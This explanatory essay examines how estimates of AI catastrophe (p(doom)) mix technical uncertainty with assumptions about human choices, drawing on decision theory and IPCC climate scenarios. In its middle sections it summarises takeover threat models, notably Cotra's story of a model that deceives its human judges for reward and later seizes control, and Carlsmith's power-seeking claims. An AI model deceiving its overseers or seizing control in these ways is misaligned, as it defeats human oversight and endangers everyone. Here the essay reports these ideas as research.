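# Choices and States of Nature in Estimates of AI Catastrophe

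## What separates a choice from a state of nature?

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction or the deaths of a large part of humanity. People in the field call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term that began in online discussion and spread widely in 2023. Researchers, executives and forecasting groups now often publish estimates, which range from a fraction of 1% to more than 30%.

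Any estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe depends both on unknown facts that nobody decides, such as how hard it is to make a very capable AI system do what its makers want, and on choices people will make, such as whether the companies building these systems slow down. Someone who reports 20% may be pessimistic about the engineering or the politics, and a listener cannot tell which from the number alone.

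Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and skill this work takes. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Race dynamics are the pressure on these companies, and on states, to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might overtake them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for a survey of 272 experts, lists this pressure as a separate risk because it makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. The alternative to racing is pacing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for it in September 2026, and Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly declared that they wanted to pace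 too.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

Also in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His forecast has a defined event (everybody dies) and a deadline (2036). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post accurately but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) traces the demand for a defined event and a deadline to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who found that experts avoid being wrong mostly by being vague. Harford adds that setting a deadline and waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

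The event being estimated can be as unclear as the date. "Doom" may mean extinction, or it may mean a takeover in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot win it back, perhaps with most people still alive. It may also mean mass death, for example from an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves governments standing. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, states at the start that he means only extinction by AI. Few writers are so careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies and runs forecasts, described Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Ronacher, writing one day later, described a range of 10–25% from Amodei as the chance of "something bad happening".

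Very different estimates can all accurately be called "the risk of AI catastrophe", because they depend on how the event is defined and on the deadline. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The same panel gave 2% to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year. The deadline also changes the estimate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an ensemble of AI models put the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

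News reports leave out such details first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the MIT page, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a civilization-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Its experts put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause such an outcome within five years at 21.5%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions". But a cyberattack that caused $101 billion in losses and no deaths would also have met the survey's threshold.

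### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard tool for separating choices from states of nature comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who published his theory of decision in 1954. In his example, which Karni (2017) reproduces in *States of nature and the nature of states*, a cook making an omelet has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. The cook must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which is still in its shell and may be rotten.

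| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The rows are acts, the columns are states, and the cells are outcomes (Savage called them "consequences"). The cook chooses the row but can't change the column, and can only use the saucer to find out which column it is. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes states as "conditions that are out of my control, but matter for what I should do". Savage defined an act by its row of outcomes, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act for the purpose of deciding.

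A *choice* is a factor that the person or body using an estimate can set. A *state of nature* is a factor that affects the outcome and that the decision-maker can learn about but cannot set. The term "of nature" is a little misleading, since many states result from other people's actions. For example, the cook has no say in whether the eggs are rotten, but the grocer who kept them on the shelf for an extra week had some. The same factor can therefore be a choice for one party and a state of nature for another, so sorting factors into the two groups requires knowing who is deciding.

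To compare rows, decision theory attaches a probability to each state and a utility, a number for how good it is, to each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Thoma's example is a plan to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living aboard is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, so the plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home is worth 100 either way, so the boat plan has a slightly higher expected utility.

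In this formula, only columns have probabilities. Thoma assigns a probability to the boat being sound but not to herself going aboard, because the calculation is meant to decide whether she should. The formula also uses the same column probabilities for every row, which is valid only if the choice of act does not change how likely each state is. This requirement is called act-independence.

### Conditional and overall estimates

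The usual p(doom) departs from this scheme by assigning probabilities to everything, including the rows. It is an *overall estimate*, meaning the probability of catastrophe when every factor is uncertain, including what people will do. A *conditional estimate* is the probability of catastrophe with one or more factors held at stated values, as in "if governments pause frontier training for two years". The factor held fixed is the *condition*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the contrast with an election: an ordinary forecasting question is whether the Democrats will win, while a conditional one is how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

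Some estimates of AI risk are conditional. Experts in the survey that gave 2% for 2050 also estimated the risk under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. Their median was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

The two sorts of estimate fit together by simple arithmetic. The textbook definition of a conditional probability, which Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, sets out in order to criticize it, is a ratio: the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. Multiply through by the probability of B and the chance of both happening equals P(B) × P(A given B). Now suppose that developers will either race or pace, with no third possibility. Every catastrophe then happens in a racing world or in a pacing world, and the two chances add up:

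P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(catastrophe given race) + P(pace) × P(catastrophe given pace)

With any number of conditions, the overall estimate is an average of the conditional estimates, each weighted by the probability of its condition. "Given" here means only that the condition holds, and a condition that someone brings about on purpose can carry a different risk from one that merely turns out to be true. The textbook ratio definition also requires B to have a probability above zero. Under it, a forecaster who is certain that developers will race has no estimate for a world in which they pace, although that may be the estimate a government most wants. Hájek rejects the definition partly because of such gaps.

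### Race or pace: an invented example

The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Alignment has a 60% chance of being easy and a 40% chance of being hard. Developers either race or pace themselves. Each cell gives the chance of catastrophe by an agreed date.

| | Alignment is easy (60%) | Alignment is hard (40%) | Risk across the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 5% | 60% | 27% |
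| Developers pace | 2% | 20% | 9.2% |

The last column is the average of each row's cells, weighted by the probability of each state. Under racing, the average is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%, and under pacing, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. Both estimates are conditional on what developers do, with alignment difficulty left uncertain.

Two forecasters could accept every number in the table and still reach different overall estimates. One doubts that rival companies and rival states will ever hold back together, and gives pacing a 25% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 9.2% + 0.75 × 27%, or 22.6%. The other thinks an agreement is likely and gives pacing a 75% chance, so his overall estimate is 13.7%. In public they would look like a pessimist and a moderate about AI, but their estimates differ only because they make different forecasts about politics. They agree about the technology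 and that pacing would cut the risk by 17.8 percentage points.

Similar overall estimates can be just as misleading. A third forecaster gives hard alignment and pacing a 20% chance each. Her risk is 16% under racing and 5.6% under pacing, so her overall estimate is 13.9%, almost the same as the second forecaster's. But she is much more optimistic than he is about the engineering and much more pessimistic about the politics, and she expects pacing to reduce the risk by 10.4 percentage points, compared with his 17.8.

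A body that could impose pacing faces a risk of 27% or 9.2%, depending on whether it does. An overall estimate, such as 22.6% or 13.7%, averages those two risks, weighted by someone's guess about how likely the body is to choose each option, so it isn't the risk of either one.

The example is coarser than Savage's theory allows. A Savage state settles the outcome of every act, whereas "alignment is hard" leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe under racing and a 40% chance of avoiding it, so the table's cells hold probabilities, while the omelet table's cells hold outcomes. Savage called a problem that specifies everything relevant a "grand world" problem, and people making real decisions use smaller ones. Karni proposes building states from the acts instead, so that a state lists the outcome each act would have. With two acts and two outcomes there are four states, namely catastrophe either way,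 catastrophe only under racing, catastrophe only under pacing, and no catastrophe. Nobody can observe the whole list. Karni's example is a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can never learn how the same operation would have gone at another. Similarly, if developers pace and all goes well, no one will learn whether racing would have gone well too.

People who worry about AI have made similar complaints before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, began a list of objections to trading p(doom) figures with "you want action-conditional doom." His second objection was that people with the same number may hold wildly different models of the world. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the post that collects these remarks, recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter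 there wanted to estimate the chance of a bad outcome given particular hidden facts about misalignment and a particular strategy against it, which corresponds to a single cell of the table above.

Some people in the same discussion defend the overall estimate, and it does have a use. For someone who controls none of the rows, developers' actions are one more state of nature, and averaging over them is correct. Gowers, a mathematician trying to work out how frightened he should be for his grandson, is roughly in that position. But when he considers what he might do about the risk, he does a different calculation. He estimates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If he means 0.1 percentage points, the result depends only on the difference between two conditional estimates, the risk with the mathematicians'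 work and the risk without it, so it is the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 50%.

Conditional estimates can also mislead. Another commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so an estimate conditional on those techniques could drastically overstate the danger, and people would still quote it as a forecast. The objection is fair, because a conditional estimate's usefulness depends on how realistic its condition is, and people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the number.

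## What do published estimates of AI catastrophe assume people will do?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord's figure is lower than the risk he would expect if nobody did much about AI, though a reader could easily confuse the two.

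He wrote that his estimates already allow for the possibility that "we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. His figures would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, meaning that concern about a risk and spending against it stay where they are today. He thought the higher figures would mislead, because people will probably respond as the dangers grow, making a catastrophe less likely.

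Ord illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for the game with two bullets in the gun, and he expects it to take one out before anyone pulls the trigger. With a six-chamber revolver, that cuts the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. These figures cover all existential risks together, so they don't show how much of the reduction comes from lower AI risk. If the AI risk also halved, its business-as-usual figure would be 1 in 5.

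Nobody could work this out from the number alone. Ord warned that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%, and 1 in 5 is well inside that range. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post that quotes the warning, adds that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. The term may cover only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a power-hungry owner. On the wider reading, the estimate depends even more on human choices, because somebody has to decide to misuse the system.

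In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates and found "no clear direction" for the overall risk from AI. Some of the developments behind this finding were changes in what people do. A race between specialist laboratories had become a race between the largest companies on Earth, which he considered bad, and governments had begun to treat extinction from AI as a serious subject, which he considered good. Researchers also learned something about the technology itself when the field moved from game-playing programs to language models. Systems trained on a vast amount of human writing have plenty of information about human values, so the remaining difficulty is to make them care about those values. Ord said of risks in general that people sometimes lower them and sometimes discover that they were always lower. An estimate can stay at 1 in 10 while the technical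 outlook improves and the political outlook worsens, or the reverse.

### Carlsmith's six claims

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the same kind of estimate as Ord's but shows how it was calculated. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, considered only the danger that AI systems seek power nobody meant them to have and humans permanently lose control. He broke this into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

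| Claim | Probability | Where human conduct comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Very little: mainly a forecast of AI progress |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Very little: mainly a question of how useful they are |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Regulation, liability and fear of a backlash make doubtful systems less attractive |
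| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Society may or may not respond well to earlier, smaller failures |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | The world may still stop the systems after the trillion-dollar damage |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product of the six is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

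Three of Carlsmith's claims involve assumptions about how people will respond. He expects a good number of "warning shots", early incidents in which weaker systems are caught lying, breaking out of a test environment or grabbing resources. The fourth claim can be true only if society fails to respond to these incidents adequately. Carlsmith expects a serious failure to lead to product recalls, new laws, and perhaps international agreements or bans. He points out that people have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and most of the world has not pursued human cloning. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and he expects the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and put pressure on everyone else to follow.

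As a rough measure of how much these responses matter, the product would be about 20% instead of 5% if the fourth and fifth claims were certain. Some of that gap reflects Carlsmith's view that the systems might be too limited to do such damage, rather than human effort. With his other probabilities unchanged, the risk in a world that never corrects its mistakes would therefore lie somewhere between 5% and 20%. He does not estimate where in that range it falls. He also says he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk, and a government could not use his total to work out how much a particular law would help.

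The total is also unstable, as Carlsmith acknowledges. When he used low and high values for each claim, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total depends heavily on the first claim, that such systems will be feasible by 2070. Someone who is sure of that claim and accepts his other estimates should give about 8%.

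### Cotra's racing company

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra fixed people's behavior at the start. She argued that a takeover by AI systems is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that they make only a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday safety but taking just the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. The third is that training based on human feedback, applied to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce systems that can advance science by themselves.

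The assumption about the training method concerns the technology, and Cotra thinks it plausible enough to be worth examining. The other two are about how people behave, and she adopted them "not because I believe they are true" but because they make a good starting point. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of a takeover tend to turn to how people would react to warning signs, or whether they would build such dangerous systems at all. She wanted to set those questions aside and see what would happen without special precautions.

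She makes her argument through a story about an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma's staff reward Alex for behavior that looks good to them. Because human judges make systematic mistakes, a model that understands its own training can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. The harm is limited while Alex is in the laboratory. Later, Magma runs many copies of Alex to speed up research, and the staff can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Seizing control then becomes the best way for the model to secure its rewards or achieve whatever other goals it has.

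The assumption about a naive safety effort matters most when the staff catch Alex trying to take control. Under that assumption, they respond in the obvious way, by penalizing the attempt heavily in training, and Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient and harder to read. A more careful company might stop, or try to find out why the attempt happened. The story would then go differently, so we can infer little about careful companies from her conclusion.

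Cotra and Carlsmith could have agreed on every fact about machine learning and still reached estimates as far apart as Cotra's "more likely than not" and Carlsmith's 5%, because the tenfold gap partly reflects different assumptions. Carlsmith's figure includes a 35% chance that the technology will not be feasible by 2070, along with several chances for society to correct itself. Cotra takes the technology as given and leaves out most of those chances for correction.

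Cotra also thought the race was plausible. Many safety researchers hoped companies would push ahead to a danger zone and then slow down. Cotra was "substantially less optimistic" because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race if it was possible, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She thought worldwide coordination was possible with a lot of preparation. She did not convert these views into an overall probability of takeover.

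### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly not specified what people will do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each participant saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

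None of the three wordings specifies what to assume about regulation, the speed of development or the care that companies take, so respondents had to forecast these themselves. The wording about human inability comes closest to specifying an assumption, but it includes that inability in the event whose probability respondents were estimating.

In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares polled the audience at a talk by Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of present AI development. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) took the simplest question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the condition that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The 89 people who answered both before and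 after the event gave an average of 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. The AI researchers, who answered without that condition, had given an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added clause may have pushed the answers up. The clause cannot explain the whole gap, and we can't tell from the poll how much it does explain. The audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answers were ranges instead of freely chosen numbers, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys. To measure the clause's effect, someone would have to ask a random half of one panel the question with the clause and the other half the question without it.

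The clause rules out interference by governments and other outsiders, but respondents still had to guess whether any company would decide to slow down on its own. It does make the six-point rise during the evening easier to interpret. If people followed the instruction, Soares must have made them more worried by changing their minds about the technology or about how companies behave when left alone, not by making them more pessimistic about governments.

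The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is much newer than the 2023 survey and reflects expert opinion more closely than a lecture audience does. Its two conditional estimates, 1% for slow AI progress and 5% for rapid progress, specify only the speed of progress, which depends partly on what people do. Progress could be slow because governments have restricted it, or because the methods have stopped working while every company still races as hard as it can. The 1% estimate covers both cases, so a government considering a restriction can't treat it as the risk it would face afterwards.

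### Estimates that name a course of action

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives different risks for different levels of effort. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he ranked second for accuracy among 413 entries in AI forecasting in 2025. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) sets out five situations, ordered by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI. More political will gives developers more lead time, the period in which they can work on safety before they have to press on.

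| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
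| E | Almost nobody | Practically nothing |

Plans C and D both aim at a "handoff", in which humans pass the work of making AI safe to AI systems that they have reason to trust. Under Plan C this happens quickly, and the result may be "janky". Under Plan D the team tries to extract useful research from the AI systems it has and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Plan E is hardly a plan, and what remains to be done there is to build political will. (The group behind the scenario *AI 2027* has since worked out its own Plan A, in *AI 2040*.)

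Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. His knowledge of machine learning is the same in both estimates, so the more than tenfold difference comes from how much people do under each plan. A forecaster who accepted his risk estimates could defend any overall figure from 7% to 75% by choosing the right odds for the five plans, and that range includes nearly every published p(doom) above 7%.

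His lower figure is a 7% chance of takeover, even with ten years of preparation and close international cooperation. That is higher than the 5% Carlsmith gave in 2021 without assuming either. The two estimates cover somewhat different events, and Carlsmith's stops at 2070, but the comparison suggests that the risk can be substantial even if people behave well.

Whether the plans are choices depends on the reader. The US government could decide to pursue Plan B and could try to bring about Plan A. An AI company can more or less choose between Plans C and D, but Plans A and B are mostly states of nature for it. A researcher on the small team in Plan D controls almost nothing except how the team spends its time. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving outcomes under Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of company staff and leaders. He could not have concluded this from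 the risks alone, since Plan E is the most dangerous and Plan A the safest, so he also had to consider how likely each plan is.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI governance researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) give a similar but qualitative account of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the one they favor, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it for a halt that could last decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies are in charge and governments interfere little, which was roughly the situation when Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too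 far ahead. The paper rates four kinds of danger in each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings come from the two researchers' own analysis and include no probabilities. But they show, as Greenblatt's single column of risks does not, that what people do can lower one danger and raise another. Moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project takes misuse from high to low, since a government can keep powerful models from terrorists, but it raises the danger of war and of a lasting tyranny. Two people who accept the whole table could therefore want opposite policies if one worries mainly about engineered pandemics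 and the other mainly about dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher hold alignment difficulty roughly constant across the scenarios. They think the necessary research may take decades and that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate loss of control lower in the National Project row, which would remove much of the case against that strategy. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt separately from its risk ratings, so the three "Low" ratings apply to a world that has managed to halt. A country that tries and fails could end up in any of the other rows.

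### The quarrel over a single number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted "action-conditional doom", also proposed that instead of asking each other for p(doom), people ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. He thinks p(doom) has become like an astrological sign that people exchange at parties to show who they are, and that most of them lack the calibration training needed to make the number meaningful.

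Raemon, the pseudonymous forum user who collected Yudkowsky's remarks in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, liked the proposal but found it harder to answer than the original question, because most people who think about AI already have an implicit p(doom) but few have a sufficient policy ready. With the split between the risk under present techniques and the risk all things considered, Raemon wanted to separate how hard superintelligence is to navigate from how competently humanity will navigate it, and to make the number depend less on someone's mood.

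Commenters raised several objections to the policy question. One asked whose policy it was: a treaty at the United Nations, a rule by American regulators, or a plan magically placed in the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and that Yudkowsky had not said whether a "sufficient" policy could leave 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A third thought this pedantic, since a person who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. The reply was that doors are much easier to reason about than the future, since nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

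I think the commenters who saw hidden probabilities in the question were right, as the attempts to fix it show. One person proposed that a policy is sufficient once preventing extinction no longer needs to be civilization's top priority. Another proposed that the risk from AI should be about the same as the background risk of nuclear war. Both proposals set a threshold of probability, so people who disagree about the probabilities will disagree about which policies are sufficient.

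The most useful answer in the thread was conditional. Its writer believed that AI superior to humans would inevitably escape control and wanted a permanent worldwide halt. If such AI requires models many times larger than today's, a military treaty between China and the United States might enforce the halt. But if a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, and the key ideas fit into a few papers, then perhaps no policy is sufficient. The answer to Yudkowsky's question therefore depends on a state of nature, and anyone who doesn't know that state has to assign it a probability before choosing a policy.

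One advantage of the policy question is that people with different estimates can want the same law. If one person thinks a testing requirement would cut the risk from 40% to 30% and another thinks it would cut it from 8% to 5%, both may support it, and arguing about whose total is right would only hinder agreement. A commenter recalled a similar case in which two people argued fruitlessly about the value of free speech but quickly agreed once they discussed particular mechanisms for social media.

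Others in the thread defended the overall number. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the danger of AI takeover without giving an overall estimate. Raemon thought it was useful for people who won't study the arguments and can reasonably defer to a rough consensus of those they trust. These uses are real, but an overall estimate also makes a particular error more likely, as an asteroid argument by a writer named Sharpe shows.

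Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will certainly hit the Earth unless space agencies deflect it, which they are able to do. An observer who is 95% sure that they will try and succeed should put the chance of a collision at 5%. Now suppose the head of the largest agency reads this estimate, decides that a 5% risk does not justify the cost of a rocket, and cancels the launch. The estimate was low only because the observer expected the launch, so it was not a reason to cancel it.

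Estimates of AI risk that include a human response are open to the same misuse. Ord's 1 in 10 would be a poor argument against precautions, since it would be higher if he didn't expect people to take them. He does not read it as such an argument, since in an interview with the podcaster Wiblin he called for preparing now, with a moratorium on superintelligence. A high estimate can also be misused as an argument for a particular precaution. If an asteroid were so large that a rocket reduced the chance of a collision only from 92% to 90%, the high risk would be a reason for alarm but a weak reason to launch the rocket.

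### Who needs which number

The overall estimate suits people who cannot affect the outcome, such as someone deciding how much to save for old age. It also suits an insurer that covers losses from AI accidents, provided the disaster leaves someone able to pay claims. The insurer will have to pay whether the accident followed from a race or happened despite a treaty, so its premiums should reflect an average over both. But an insurer that makes cover depend on safety measures needs to know the risk with and without them, because it is choosing whether to require them.

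A funder who can support work aimed at different futures needs the conditional estimate of risk for each future and the weight each future gets in the overall estimate. One commenter described constantly considering whether to work on situations like Greenblatt's Plan A or like his Plan D. In an invented example, one grant would cut the risk by 10 percentage points in a world with strong international cooperation, which has a 10% chance, and a second grant of the same size would cut it by 4 points in a world where a small team works almost alone, which has a 40% chance. The first grant lowers the overall risk by 1 point and the second by 1.6 points, so the second is better, but a funder with only the conditional estimates would have chosen the first.

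A government or company deciding what to do needs a separate estimate for each of its own options, as in the race-or-pace example. A legislature voting on a pause can't be certain how other countries will react if the pause passes or if it fails, so it should weight their possible reactions by how likely they are in each case.

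## How did climate assessment deal with risks that depend on human choices?

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. How much the planet warms depends partly on physics, which nobody decides, and partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, therefore gives conditional estimates. It assumes a path of emissions and estimates how likely a given amount of warming is on that path.

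### Warming, given a scenario

Researchers begin with a storyline about how population, the economy and policy might develop. Energy and land-use modellers turn the storyline into yearly emissions, and the storyline and emissions together are called a scenario. Climate modellers run the emissions through their models, and the IPCC then judges how much warming to expect.

The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* estimates warming under each of five emissions scenarios. For the intermediate scenario, the panel judged that average warming in 2081–2100 was "very likely" (at least 90% probable) to be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C above the level of 1850–1900. This probability assumes that emissions follow that scenario, and the panel gave no probability that they will.

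Projected warming was 1.0–1.8 °C in the lowest of the five scenarios and 3.3–5.7 °C in the highest. The lowest scenario's range is entirely below the intermediate scenario's, so the choice between those two paths affects warming more than nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the physics.

### The dispute over probabilities

Leaving scenarios unweighted caused an argument after the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. The report contained 40 scenarios based on four storylines, and none included new climate policies. A1 was a world of fast growth and open markets, and A2 a divided world with slower growth. In B1, countries cooperated on environmental and social problems, and B2 was a more regional world with moderate trends. The IPCC assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, told readers that none was a "best guess", and recommended using several.

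Stephen Schneider, an American climatologist, objected that people deciding how to respond to climate change need to know how likely the outcomes are. If experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will invent worse ones themselves. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that experts have techniques for controlling the well-known biases in such judgments, while decision-makers usually don't. Schneider also pointed out that it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is.

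Some evidence supports his prediction. To estimate probabilities for future warming, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios they used in 2001 as equally likely. Equal weights make a kind of future more probable whenever modellers happen to write more scenarios about it. Politicians and diplomats may do worse. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study of delegates to the 2015 Paris climate summit, whose probabilities for a full set of possible outcomes added up to far more than 100%.

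Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that social systems are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study. The warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide has one true value, which researchers can narrow down by comparing models with past temperatures, but there is no such value for how far countries will cooperate in 2070. They argued that putting a probability on that cooperation would hide ignorance behind an expert opinion with no real basis. Schneider answered that scientists also often have to give probabilities for physical systems they can't measure.

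The scenario team gave two reasons for not assigning probabilities, ignorance and the influence of society's choices, and they support different conclusions. Ignorance justifies wide ranges and low confidence, but someone who has to act still needs some probabilities. A city building a sea wall can't set the world's emissions, so for the city they are a state of nature. If it wants a wall that fails no more than once in a hundred years, the height it needs depends heavily on how likely very high emissions are. The influence of society's choices is a better reason to leave out probabilities, but only for the people making those choices, and a single government makes only a small part of them.

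### Policies that work in many futures

Nakicenovic then helped develop a third position. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues called the usual method "predict-then-act", because analysts agree on probabilities and then look for the policy with the best expected result. They thought this worked badly under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or what counts as a good outcome.

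Their alternative starts from the policies. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of possible futures and test each policy in all of them. They look for a policy that performs well compared with the others in most futures, then study the cases where it fails. Sometimes a cheap extra measure protects against those cases. If not, the analysts work out how likely the bad cases would have to be for another policy to be better, so decision-makers only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

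In the invented race-or-pace example, pacing cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if alignment was easy and by 40 points if it was hard. Suppose a government considers pacing worthwhile if the expected cut is at least 10 points. It should then pace if the probability of hard alignment is above about 19%. Two ministers who put that probability at 30% and 80% would both favor pacing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before acting.

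Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method also involves subjective choices. Analysts have to choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to test, and they may never test a policy they think is politically impossible. Lempert and colleagues also say that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can put firm limits on a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

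### Probabilities inside each storyline

Another compromise was to assign probabilities to outcomes within each storyline but not to the storylines themselves. The demographer Brian O'Neill had done this for population, arguing that people can judge trends more sensibly once they know what sort of world to assume. Economic growth, for example, is hard to forecast in general but somewhat easier if we assume that trade barriers are rising.

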